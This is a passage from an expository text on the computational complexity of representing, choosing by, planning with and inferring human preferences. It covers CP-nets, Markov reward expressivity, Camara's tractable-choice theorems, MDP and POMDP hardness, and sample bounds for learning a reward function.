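That preference is contrived, but people often state more ordinary preferences in a form that causes similar trouble, such as "with fish, I'd rather have white wine." AI researchers write such rules as *conditional preference networks*, or CP-nets. Each rule gives the preferred value of one feature, depending on some of the others and with everything else unchanged. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes a diner who prefers red wine if the food is meat and white if it is fish, and who also prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white. If the waiter brings red wine and fish,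 the diner can improve the meal by changing either the wine or the food. Each such change is an *improving flip*, and one outcome beats another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. No flip improves red wine with meat, or white wine with fish, so the rules don't rank those two meals against each other.

A CP-net with thirty features may fit on a page, but finding out whether one outcome beats another means looking for a chain of improving flips between them, which may pass through exponentially many outcomes. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this comparison is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general. Their proof starts from STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems in which every action has preconditions and effects. They split up actions that have several effects, then turn each action into a preference. For example, "if the drawer is open, the robot can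 pick up the spoon" becomes "if the drawer is open, holding the spoon is better than not holding it". A chain of improvements from the starting state to the goal is then a plan, and deciding whether a plan exists was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

Planning stays just as hard when preferences cannot be circular. The proof shows this by adding a binary counter that goes up by one with each action, so no chain of actions can return to its start. Detecting circular preferences is also PSPACE-complete. Suppose a diner prefers meat to fish when the wine is red, white wine to red when the dish is meat, fish to meat when the wine is white, and red wine to white when the dish is fish. Each preference seems harmless, but the diner can go through all four meals, preferring each to the one before, and arrive back at the first.

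Comparison gets easier when the dependencies between features form no loops. It is then in NP under certain assumptions, and in P under further ones. With a utility function, comparison is easy if the function is quick to compute, since it only requires computing two numbers and seeing which is larger. So whether a person can use a compact ranking depends a good deal on its form. A machine that collects preferences in the way people naturally express them may therefore end up with a ranking that is hard to use.

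### Orderings that no step-by-step reward expresses

The assistance game and most other formal models use a compact form, the sum of step rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that this form cannot always express three things a designer might want to convey to a learning agent: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For each of the three, there are environments where no reward function that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state can convey it.

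A small example shows why. Maya alternates between lunch and dinner, and at each meal she cooks or orders. She wants to cook exactly one of the two and doesn't care which. Let cooking and ordering score *a* and *b* at lunch, and *c* and *d* at dinner. The two policies she likes score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two she dislikes score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the policies she likes can't both score higher than the ones she dislikes. Discounting multiplies the dinner scores by a fixed factor, so the same argument holds.

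Including her lunch choice in the state at dinner solves this, because the reward can then go to doing the opposite. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards fail on this same pattern and that reward machines and temporal logic, two richer formats, succeed. Reward machines attach a small memory to the reward, and temporal logic uses formulas that describe whole sequences of events. Using several reward functions at once also works, since together they can pick out any set of deterministic policies, according to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023).

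Some of the failures don't matter for Russell's purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses an example in which a designer accepts one policy and rejects another, although the two differ only in a state that neither reaches. No reward function can value one above the other. But both policies produce the same future, so a ranking of futures doesn't need to distinguish them.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. These algorithms are useful to an engineer with a modest list of comparisons. But the ordering is part of the input, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to its input would have to read through an entire ordering of a billion futures.

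### Many decisions at once

The salesman's problem shows that choosing by one particular ranking is hard. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara set out to classify whole families of utility functions by whether anyone could choose by them. Camara models a person who faces *n* decisions together, such as what to do with each of *n* assets. For each decision, she picks one gamble from a short menu. An outcome is a list of *n* numbers between 0 and 1, for example the return on each asset, and her utility depends on the whole list. All the gambles depend on the same random draw, so the return on one asset can go up exactly when another goes down.

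Camara calls a decision-maker's choices *rational* if they maximise the average of some continuous utility function, even one she wouldn't recognise as her own. Her choices are *tractable* if some algorithm could produce them in time polynomial in the length of the menus' description. If she faces a hundred decisions with two gambles each, the menus list 200 gambles but allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of choices.

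If her utility is additively separable, she can ignore the combinations and choose the best gamble for each decision separately, and the result is optimal. Economists call this *narrow choice bracketing*. Camara proves that a person's choices are both rational and narrowly bracketed if and only if the utility function they reveal is additively separable.

Theorem 1 concerns symmetric utility functions, for which swapping two entries in the list doesn't change the utility. Camara proves that maximising the average of such a function is NP-hard unless the function is additively separable. An investor who cares only about total income has a symmetric utility function, *f*(x₁ + … + xₙ), and it is additively separable only if *f* is a straight line, which makes her indifferent between £50 for certain and a coin toss for £100. If she is at all averse to risk, she can't always choose optimally in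 polynomial time, unless P = NP. Taking logarithms or otherwise rescaling her utility doesn't help, because choices between gambles depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order.

The difficulty here comes largely from uncertain returns. If every option had a certain return and she preferred more to less, she could choose the option with the highest return from each menu. The hard cases arise because gambles that look equally good individually can be good or bad in combination.

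### The proof for one utility function

Camara's first example is a shopper who likes all fruit equally but can eat only one before the rest spoil. Her utility is the largest entry in the list, max(x₁, …, xₙ). Suppose that for apples and for oranges, she can choose a voucher that gives her the fruit if a coin lands heads or one that gives it to her if the same coin lands tails. Choosing heads for one fruit and tails for the other guarantees her a fruit, while choosing heads for both leaves her without any half the time. Someone who considers apples and oranges separately sees no difference between the vouchers.

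To show that this shopper's problem is hard, Camara translates a known hard problem into vouchers. In MAX 2-SAT, each clause joins two conditions with "or", and the task is to make as many clauses true as possible. Take three yes-or-no variables, *p*, *q* and *r*, and three clauses:

1. *p* or *q*
2. not-*p* or *r*
3. not-*q* or not-*r*

The wheel has equal sectors, one per clause, and each variable is represented by a fruit with two vouchers, "true" and "false". A voucher yields one fruit in every sector whose clause that truth value would make true. So *p*-true yields a fruit in sector 1 and *p*-false in sector 2. The vouchers for *q* yield fruit in sectors 1 and 3, and those for *r* in sectors 2 and 3.

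Each voucher pays in exactly one of the three sectors, so looking at them one at a time doesn't help the shopper choose. But if she takes *p*-true, *q*-false and *r*-true, the vouchers pay in three different sectors and she is certain to get a fruit. If she takes all three "true" vouchers, *p* and *q* both pay in sector 1 and none pays in sector 3, so her chance drops to two in three. Of the eight combinations, two guarantee a fruit and the other six give her a two-in-three chance.

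Her chance of getting a fruit always equals the share of clauses that her selection makes true. If she could find the best selection from every such menu in polynomial time, her choices would give a polynomial-time solution to MAX 2-SAT, because writing out the vouchers and reading off her answer are both quick. MAX 2-SAT is NP-hard, so P would equal NP.

The proof needs more care for most utility functions. Suppose the shopper's utility is the square of the total, as for an investor who enjoys risk. A clause with two true conditions would then score 4 and a clause with one would score 1, although MAX 2-SAT counts them equally. Camara splits each sector into three parts, one for each way of making the clause true: both conditions hold, only the second holds, or only the first holds. A voucher pays in a part if it agrees with that part's description. It pays √(2/3), about 0.82, in the first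 part and 1 in the other two. These payments give a true clause an average utility of 14/9, whether one or both of its conditions hold, and a false clause 6/9, so maximising utility again means maximising the number of true clauses.

For the full theorem, Camara shows that any symmetric function that isn't additively separable has some pair of values for which having the same value twice is, on average, either better or worse than having one of each. If it is better, he builds a menu that encodes MAX 2-SAT, and if it is worse, he builds one that encodes the problem of making as few clauses true as possible, which is also NP-hard.

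### When some decisions hang together

Few preferences over a life are symmetric. Where Alice lives affects her other choices far more than her choice of napkins does. Camara's second group of results covers asymmetric preferences and allows some interaction between decisions.

Camara's example is a consumer choosing where to live, how much sunscreen to buy and whether to get a winter coat. Sunscreen and coats don't interact directly, but both depend on location. If the shops run out of sunscreen, she may decide against the sunny city and then need a coat. She can still work out the best sunscreen choice and the best coat choice separately for each city, then pick the city with the best overall plan. With ten cities and fifty products that she either buys or doesn't, this takes about a thousand evaluations, compared with about 10¹⁶ possible combinations. He calls the method *dynamic choice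 bracketing*. It borrows from dynamic programming, which planners use to work backwards through time.

To define how much interaction is too much, he draws a dot for each decision and draws a line between two dots if the utility function can't be split into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. He then looks for the largest group of dots, all joined to one another, that he can make by deleting dots and merging dots that share a line. The size of that group is the graph's *Hadwiger number*. If Maya enjoys a takeaway only as a change from the previous night, her evenings form a chain and the number is two, however many evenings there are. If she cares about the balance of the whole month, every evening may be joined to every other, which would make the number thirty.

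A utility function is *Hadwiger separable* if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Ignoring constants, a thousand decisions can then contain a knot of up to about ten, and a million decisions a knot of up to about twenty. By Theorem 3, if a utility function is Hadwiger separable and quick to compute, a form of dynamic bracketing finds the best choices from these menus in polynomial time. The algorithm may need *advice*, which is information worked out beforehand that depends only on the size of the problem, such as which decisions interact.

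Theorem 2 is the converse: if choices are rational and tractable, the utility function behind them is Hadwiger separable. The proof assumes a strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no algorithm can solve 3SAT in less than exponential time, even with advice. The algorithm of October 2026 does so without advice, so the assumption is false. Camara derives a weaker result from a different conjecture, that NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time even with advice. Under that conjecture, choosing is still intractable if the Hadwiger number grows as fast as some fixed power of the number of decisions, such as its square root. His proof no longer shows that choosing is intractable for utility functions between these and the Hadwiger separable ones, such as those whose Hadwiger number grows like the square of the logarithm.

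Theorem 1 relies only on the assumption that P ≠ NP, so the investor's predicament is unchanged. The paper has not yet been published in a journal. Camara lists it as a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* has invited him to revise. He announced the same two main conclusions in a talk also called *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2024).

### Good choices that fit no utility function

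A person whose true objective is intractable has to settle for less than the best. Camara's Theorem 4 shows that for many such objectives, it is a bad idea to maximise a simpler utility function instead.

Suppose an investor wants to maximize the expected square root of her total return from a hundred assets. Payoffs depend on the spin of a wheel with 102 equal sectors. For each asset she can take a *private* gamble, which pays 1 in a sector unique to that asset, or a *shared* gamble, which pays 1 in the same last two sectors for every asset. The shared gamble pays twice as often, so an investor who brackets narrowly, judging each choice on its own, takes it a hundred times. She gets 100 in two sectors and nothing in the others, for an average utility of 2 × 10 ÷ 102, or about 0.20. A hundred private gambles would have given her 0.98. With ten thousand assets and 10,002 sectors, narrow bracketing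 would give her 0.02.

A greedy method does much better. The investor chooses for the first asset as if the others didn't exist, then for the second given her first choice, and so on. She starts with a shared gamble. For the second asset, another shared gamble would raise her utility from 1 to 1.41 in two sectors, a total gain of 0.83, while a private one would add 1 in a fresh sector. So she takes the private gamble, and does the same for every remaining asset. Her average utility is 101/102, the best possible here.

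Camara proves that the greedy method gets at least half of the best possible average if the objective has diminishing returns and never falls when returns rise. He also proves that for many such objectives, including the square root, no rational and tractable way of choosing guarantees any fixed fraction of the best average as the number of decisions grows. His proof uses the bound from Theorem 2, but the weaker bound that still holds is enough to show that the guaranteed fraction falls to zero.

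The greedy investor isn't rational in Camara's sense, because her choices give the first asset absolute priority over the second, and no continuous utility function does that. She could do better still by computing both the bracketed and the greedy selections and keeping the better one. An observer would then find her choices even harder to explain, because the rule she seemed to follow would change from menu to menu. Camara calls the result a trilemma because, for these objectives, choices can be any two of rational, tractable and approximately optimal, but not all three. He concludes that people may have good reason to make choices that fit no utility function. An observer would be wrong to infer from such choices that the investor has no stable objective.

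### What a record of choices can show

An earlier paper, *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (Echenique, Golovin and Wierman, 2010), seems to suggest the opposite for the textbook consumer, who buys the best bundle of goods the budget allows. It proves that if any utility function explains a set of observed purchases, so does one that a computer can maximise in polynomial time. In this setting, computational limits have "no empirical consequences whatsoever".

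The two results are compatible, partly because Camara's consumer faces risk and the consumer in Echenique and colleagues' paper does not. The more important difference is that Echenique and colleagues start from a finite record of purchases, while Camara's theorems apply to everything a person would choose from every possible menu. Camara points out that tractability does not limit what someone picks from any finite collection of menus, because an algorithm could have memorised the right answers. The algorithm would have to fail on some menu outside that collection.

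A record of someone's choices is less relevant to a theory of preferences over complete futures than the preferences themselves, because Russell's definition covers futures that nobody will ever be offered. An observer can always fit a manageable utility function to a consistent shopper's receipts, but the function may be wrong about next year's purchases, and the fit doesn't show that the shopper's own preferences are equally manageable.

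### Are Savage's axioms intractable?

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use the complexity argument against Savage's theory as a whole. They begin with his first axiom, which requires a person to have a consistent preference between any two available acts. Ten goods make 1,024 possible baskets, and they calculate that a consumer would need up to 102,247,563 comparisons to rank them. They infer from numbers like this that complete preferences are implausible.

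The calculation is mistaken because its formula gives the number of ways to rank ten items, with ties allowed. The 1,024 baskets form 523,776 pairs, and an efficient sorting method needs only about 9,000 comparisons to rank them. A corrected count would still be unmanageably large for the 40,000 products cited for an American supermarket. But that count measures the work of writing out the whole ranking, and a person can prefer one basket to another without having compared all the others.

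In their main example, a hiker has ten items, each with a value and a weight, and a rucksack that holds a weight of 265. Finding the most valuable load is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Ranking the possible loads is trivial, since the hiker only has to add up the values. If she packs items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing else fits, her load is worth 322. The best load has three items worth 141, 74 and 160, or 375 in total, and weighs exactly 265. She would prefer that load as soon as somebody showed it to her. Her preferences are complete, but she lacks a quick way to find the best load.

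Bossaerts and colleagues are more persuasive about the difficulty of finding the best option. Defenders of Savage often reply that people needn't calculate anything, because the theory only requires them to choose *as if* they maximised utility. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that if someone's choices always match the solution of an intractable problem, then that person has somehow solved it. This seems right as a reply to anyone who claims that people always choose optimally. It doesn't count against Russell's position, which is that people have preferences but often fail to get what they would most prefer.

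They also argue that approximation does not avoid this difficulty in general, because guaranteeing even a near-optimal solution is intractable for many problems. The knapsack problem is an exception, since known algorithms get within any chosen percentage of the best load in polynomial time.

### What worst-case proofs leave open

All the hardness results in this section are about methods that must succeed on every case. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. A sensible person would run it for a minute and choose something reasonable if it hadn't finished, so she would choose optimally 99% of the time. Camara thinks this shows a fault in the usual definition of rationality, which requires an optimal choice from every menu, and not in the definition of tractability. Either way, his theorems don't imply that she usually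 chooses badly.

His answer to a second objection, that people are not computers, is stronger. The theorems don't depend on how brains work. If somebody could reliably make the choices he classes as intractable, other people could solve scheduling or routing problems by turning them into menus and seeing what she chose, but nobody has found such a person.

Researchers mostly don't know whether everyday decisions contain the hard cases. The vouchers in Camara's proof pay out in a pattern copied from a logic puzzle, and a real investor's assets may move together in much simpler ways. Bossaerts and colleagues report that the hardest cases of several NP-complete problems lie in a narrow range, and they acknowledge that people may never meet the worst ones. But they also say that many of the real-world cases researchers have examined turned out to be hard. Narrow bracketing is common, and Ellis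 and Freeman (2020) found in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* that it best describes 74% of their subjects. But people may bracket narrowly for reasons unrelated to exponential growth.

Complexity theory also doesn't account for some of the difficulty people have in comparing options. If a utility function is quick to compute, using it to compare two options is computationally easy, even when the options are very different. Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose a model of why people still struggle with some pairs. In it, a comparison is easier when the options have similar features, and when one option is close to being better in every respect. Two months of Maya's dinners that differ on a single evening would be easy to compare. The library and the mine differ in almost everything, and each has large advantages, so Alice could find them hard to compare even if her utility function were a plain sum.

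## Proofs about planning with a known ranking

Suppose someone has written down Alice's utility function and given it to a machine, along with an accurate model of what each action leads to. The machine can score any future, so it only has to find a good plan. The huge number of possible futures does not by itself prevent this.

### Bellman's recursion on a grid

A robot stands on a ten-by-ten grid. At each of 50 steps it moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. Every square has a score, which the robot collects whenever a step ends there. The utility of a path is the sum of its 50 scores. There are 4⁵⁰ sequences of moves, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that scored a billion of them a second would need 40 trillion years to score them all.

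*Dynamic programming*, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best sequence with about 20,000 small calculations. It works backwards from the end:

1. With no steps left, the robot can earn nothing more, so every square has the value 0.
2. With one step left, the value of a square is the highest score the robot can collect with a single move from there.
3. With two steps left, the computer takes each of the four moves and adds the score it earns to the one-step value of the square it leads to. The largest of the four sums is the two-step value.
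4. The computer repeats this for three steps, four steps and so on up to fifty, using only the previous table of values each time.

As a formula, V*ₕ*(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + V*ₕ₋₁*(s′)], where *h* is the number of steps left and s′ is the square that action a leads to from s. Suppose that, with two steps left, moving up earns 3 points and leads to a square with a one-step value of 4, while moving right earns 5 points and leads to a square with a one-step value of 1. Moving up is better, with a total of 7 compared with 6, although moving right earns more immediately.

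With a hundred squares, fifty steps and four moves, the computer does 20,000 sums. If it also records the best move each time, it has a complete policy for every starting square. When moves can go wrong, the last term becomes an average over the squares where the robot might land. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a running time on the order of K⁴ for at most K states, K actions and K steps. The fourth factor of K comes from averaging over next states.

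The method depends on two properties of the problem. First, the rewards add up, so the points the robot already has don't affect which continuation is best. Second, the robot's square and the number of steps left are all that matters about the past for the future. On average, about eleven trillion sequences lead to each square at step 25. The computer works out the best remaining 25 steps from each square once, and the answer holds for every sequence that leads there.

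Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning in an MDP is P-complete, whether or not the plan has a final step. Planning therefore takes polynomial time, although splitting the work among many processors probably can't speed it up greatly. For plans with a final step, this assumes that the number of steps isn't huge compared with the size of the rest of the problem's description. A horizon of Russell's twenty trillion motor choices takes only fourteen digits to write, but Bellman's method would need twenty trillion rounds. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Balaji and colleagues that planning is EXP-hard when the horizon is written as a number.

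### A preference about the whole path

Now suppose the robot's owner wants it to visit each square at most once. Two paths reach the same square with ten steps left, but only one of them has already been through the valuable square next door. The robot can still visit that valuable square if it took the other path, so the value of its current square with ten steps left now depends on the path it took.

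The usual fix is to add the set of visited squares to the state. A hundred squares have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, which equals 4⁵⁰. The robot can't produce most of these sets in fifty steps, but the number it can produce still grows exponentially with the size of the grid.

There is probably no fast general method either. Suppose a robot on a grid with some squares missing has just enough steps to visit all the others, and earns a point for each new square. It can earn every point only if some path goes through every square exactly once. Itai, Papadimitriou and Szwarcfiter proved in 1982 that deciding whether such a path exists is NP-complete, although it is easy for a complete rectangle.

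Settling for a good path instead of the best one doesn't help in general. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study rewards with diminishing returns, as when a drone surveying gorilla nests learns less from an area it has already covered. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score on every such problem, even if chance plays no part. The proof assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems in quasi-polynomial time, which for a problem of size *n* grows roughly like *n* to a power of log *n*.

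Planning is easier when the past gradually stops mattering. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers drones that monitor traffic on a road network. A road's value drops to zero when a drone looks at it, then recovers to a share 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its full value after ℓ steps. A single drone that plans using its last *m* positions loses at most a share e^(−β(*m*+1)) of the best possible score. With β = 0.5 and a memory of three positions, it gets at least 86% of that score. On a hundred-point grid where the drone moves to a neighbouring point or stays put at each step, it has to distinguish at most 12,500 combinations of present and remembered positions.

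For a team of such drones that plan one after another, the guarantee falls to 46%. If β is zero, a road never recovers, so only the first look counts and the guarantee no longer holds. Maya's taste for a takeaway as a change from last night's dinner is like a road that recovers fast, while a wish never to repeat a dinner would correspond to a β of zero. Camara's theorems contain a similar distinction for decisions made all at once.

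### Short descriptions of large worlds

The grid has only a hundred states. A kitchen robot's state is a list of facts, such as whether the drawer is open and whether the pan is hot, and each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Three hundred such facts give 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. His recursion still gives the right answer, but it has to compute a value for every state.

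This is consistent with the proof that MDP planning takes polynomial time, because that proof measures time against the size of a table listing every state. Engineers instead describe a kitchen with a few hundred facts and rules for how actions change them. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) reports that, measured against this shorter description, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXP-complete in general, even if the planner always sees the full state. It is PSPACE-complete if the plan may run for only a polynomial number of steps. The general result rules out polynomial-time planning without relying on any conjecture.

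A good policy can also be slow to use. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in some MDPs, any policy with substantially less computing time per decision than the best policy performs arbitrarily worse. The proof constructs these MDPs by putting descriptions of computer programs into the states, so it doesn't show how common such MDPs are.

### When the planner cannot see the state

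If the robot on the grid can't observe its position and receives only one of two signals after each move, its best next move may depend on all its past moves and signals. With four moves and two signals, there are 8⁵⁰ possible histories over fifty steps, or about 10⁴⁵. The planner can replace each history with a belief, which assigns a probability to the robot being on each square. Bellman's recursion then works on beliefs, because a belief summarises the past as completely as the robot's square did when its position was known. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number needed to approximate them all closely enough grows exponentially with the number of squares.

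Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy in a POMDP with a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when the input lists every state in a table. A small example shows the connection with logic, using the three clauses from Camara's vouchers: *p* or *q*, not-*p* or *r*, and not-*q* or not-*r*. One clause is picked at random. Without knowing which, the robot sets *p*, *q* and *r* to true or false, and it loses a point if the chosen clause comes out false. To be sure of losing nothing, it has to make all three clauses true. With three conditions in each clause instead of two, finding such a plan means solving 3SAT, so planning is at least NP-hard.

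The proof gets from there to PSPACE by letting chance set some of the variables while the robot watches. If chance sets *q* first, the robot can always avoid a loss by making *p* and *r* both false when *q* is true, and both true when *q* is false. If the robot has to set *p* before it sees *q*, no plan is safe. If it makes *p* true, *q* may also come out true, and then the second clause requires *r* to be true while the third requires it to be false. If it makes *p* false, *q* may also come out false, and the first clause fails. With longer clauses and many alternating turns, deciding whether a safe plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as it is for Hex.

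Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that exact planning stays PSPACE-hard even if the robot sees the true state half the time. A perfect plan also has to work when the robot never sees it. Over fifty steps, the chance of that is about one in 10¹⁵, and nobody designing a real robot would care about a loss that unlikely.

Other proofs cover differences that people would care about. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms either can't or probably can't guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best. Writing down a good policy may be infeasible too. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) proves that even some approximately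 optimal policies have no description of quasi-polynomial length, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

More information can also make planning harder. Pla and colleagues consider a planner who learns, before each move, exactly where every possible sequence of the next few moves would lead, as a navigation app might forecast the traffic on each route. Planning takes polynomial time with a one-step preview but is NP-hard when the preview covers two or more steps. The planner can always ignore the preview and do as well as before, so the extra difficulty is in making the best use of it.

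### Plans without a last step

Some questions about POMDPs with no final step are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main result, due to Madani, Hanks and Condon. Suppose a planner wants to know the highest probability with which it can eventually reach some goal. No program can estimate this probability to within a third for every POMDP, however much time and memory it has.

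The result depends on distant events counting as much as near ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 50 contributes at most about half a percent of the highest possible total, so a planner can ignore it and solve a fifty-step problem. That problem is solvable, though it may take a very long time. Even with discounting, the exact question of whether some policy reaches a given discounted total is undecidable.

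Fijalkow and colleagues also identify a large class of POMDPs for which a program can approximate the chance of reaching a goal to any desired precision. In these POMDPs, once a planner knows the state, it never loses track of it. The class includes problems where everything is visible except one component that never changes, like the preference parameter θ in an assistance game. Their main theorem guarantees that the calculation ends but sets no limit on how long it takes.

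### Two planners who cannot talk

Planning for a team is harder still if its members see different things and can't share what they see. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. So no polynomial-time algorithm can exist for it, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

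Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to cover a square floor with tiles from a small set of types, following rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other. Each robot sees one randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, if their tiles for neighbouring positions break the rules, or if the corner has the wrong tile. They can be sure of never losing a point only if both their policies contain the same correct tiling of the whole floor.

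A floor of 1,024 by 1,024 has over a million positions, but forty coin tosses are enough to pick two of them at random. A short planning problem can therefore require an enormous policy. If one planner saw both positions, it could choose two tiles that fit together. An assistance game also has two players with different information, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it reduces to a POMDP.

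### Sampling a few futures

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, plan from the present state without computing a value for every state. Their planner uses a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one possible next state. The planner tries each of its *k* actions *C* times from the present state, then does the same from every state the simulator returns, to a depth of *H* steps. It then works backwards through the tree using Bellman's method, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each point. With two actions, three samples of each and a depth of three, the tree has 6³ = 216 endpoints.

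In general, the amount of computation is about (*kC*)ᴴ, however many states there are. A few samples give a poor picture of all the states that might come next, but the planner needs only their average value. The number of samples needed to estimate that average well doesn't depend on the number of states.

The amount of computation grows exponentially with the depth instead. Suppose there are two actions, each step earns at most 1 point, and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy is worth more than 10. To guarantee a policy within 1 point of the best, the paper's formulas require a depth of 79 and a tree with roughly 10⁸⁷⁰ endpoints. Some exponential growth is unavoidable for any planner that has only a simulator. Kearns and colleagues imagine a tree of depth H that branches in two at every step, with a single reward at one random endpoint. The planner has to try on the order of 2ᴴ paths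 to find the reward.

A planner can save work by merging points at the same depth that represent the same state. The tree is then never wider than the number of reachable states. On the ten-by-ten grid, this reduces 4⁵⁰ paths to the 20,000 sums of dynamic programming. A planner can also stop early and estimate the value of each endpoint, as chess programs and Hammond's village planners do.

Some of the simulated assistants discussed later rely on Monte Carlo tree search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the sparse-sampling result to explain why this method works in very large worlds if it looks only a limited distance ahead. This can't be the whole explanation, because programs that work in practice search far smaller trees than the theorem requires and concentrate on promising branches, which the theorem doesn't cover.

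### Observations that reveal enough

The most useful way around the hardness of POMDPs so far is to assume that the sensors are reasonably good. Golowich and colleagues formalize this assumption as a condition called *observability*. Any belief about where the robot is implies a probability distribution over sensor readings. Observability requires that, for any two beliefs, these distributions differ by at least a fixed fraction *f* of the difference between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true square half the time and a random square otherwise meets the condition with *f* = ½. The condition doesn't restrict how the robot moves, which is useful because an engineer can often buy a better sensor but can't change the laws of motion.

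With such sensors, mistakes about the distant past fade. If the planner starts from a belief that gives every square the same probability, then after *t* steps its expected error is at most (1 − *f*⁴)ᵗ times the number of states. It therefore needs to remember only a recent stretch of moves and readings, whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so an approximately optimal policy takes quasi-polynomial time to find. For *n* = 1,000, *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The constants are large, though. On the hundred-square grid with the half-right sensor, the formula guarantees an error below 0.01 only after 143 steps, and the robot takes only fifty steps.

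Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm could do much better, but their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the algorithm of October 2026 refuted. A weaker assumption is probably enough to rule out a polynomial-time planner, because the same construction would use one to solve 3SAT in roughly exp(√n) time, far faster than the new algorithm does.

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues proved a similar result under a weaker condition, *decodability*. It requires a way to guess the state from the latest reading with at least a fixed probability ρ of being right, whatever the true state is. If ρ is ½, the chance that ten guesses in a row are wrong is about one in a thousand. The planner doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep a probability for each possibility and use those probabilities to plan.

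A sensor that reports only the robot's row shows how observability and decodability differ. It can't distinguish the left end of a row from the right end, so it fails observability completely. But a random guess among the row's ten squares is right a tenth of the time, so ρ is 1/10. Decodability is also easier to check, because a computer can find the best ρ for a sensor in polynomial time, while finding the best *f* is NP-hard.

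Neither condition suits a machine that is unsure what a person wants. A guessing rule picks only one state for each reading, so ρ can't exceed the number of possible readings divided by the number of states. Suppose the machine observes everything except which of a million rankings the person has, and at each step the person takes one of ten actions. Then ρ is at most 1/100,000. The exponent in the running time is proportional to 1/ρ, so the guarantee is useless here, even if the person's actions over many steps would eventually reveal the ranking.

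## Proofs about inferring a ranking from behaviour

An assistant is usually in the position of that last machine, which can observe everything except what the person wants. Three things can stop it from working out the person's ranking. It may have too little evidence, the evidence may fit several rankings equally well no matter how much of it there is, or the machine may have enough evidence but too little time for the calculation.

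### How many answers it takes

Suppose a designer describes a person's reward function with 400 weights, one for each feature of a situation the person might care about, and allows ten values for each weight, which gives 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates. A yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining candidates, and 10⁴⁰⁰ lies between 2¹³²⁸ and 2¹³²⁹, so a machine needs at least 1,329 answers to be sure of identifying the right one. At one answer a second, that takes about 22 minutes. Maya's interviewer, who had no such description, needed about 3 × 10¹⁰ answers.

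Mistakes raise the minimum number of answers, but not by much. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each answer carries about half a bit of information, and the machine needs roughly 2,500 answers.

Almost all of the saving comes from assuming that 400 weights can describe what the person wants. If that assumption is wrong, more answers of the same kind won't help. Suppose a machine that gives each meal its own score is learning from the version of Maya who wants to cook exactly one of lunch and dinner. She would rather cook only lunch than cook both, which counts against cooking dinner. She would also rather cook only dinner than cook neither, which counts equally in favour of it. The evidence about lunch cancels in the same way. The best-fitting scores are therefore all zero, and a thousand more answers would only raise the probability the machine assigns to Maya not caring. Its designer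 would have to notice how badly it predicts her choices and add new candidate rankings.

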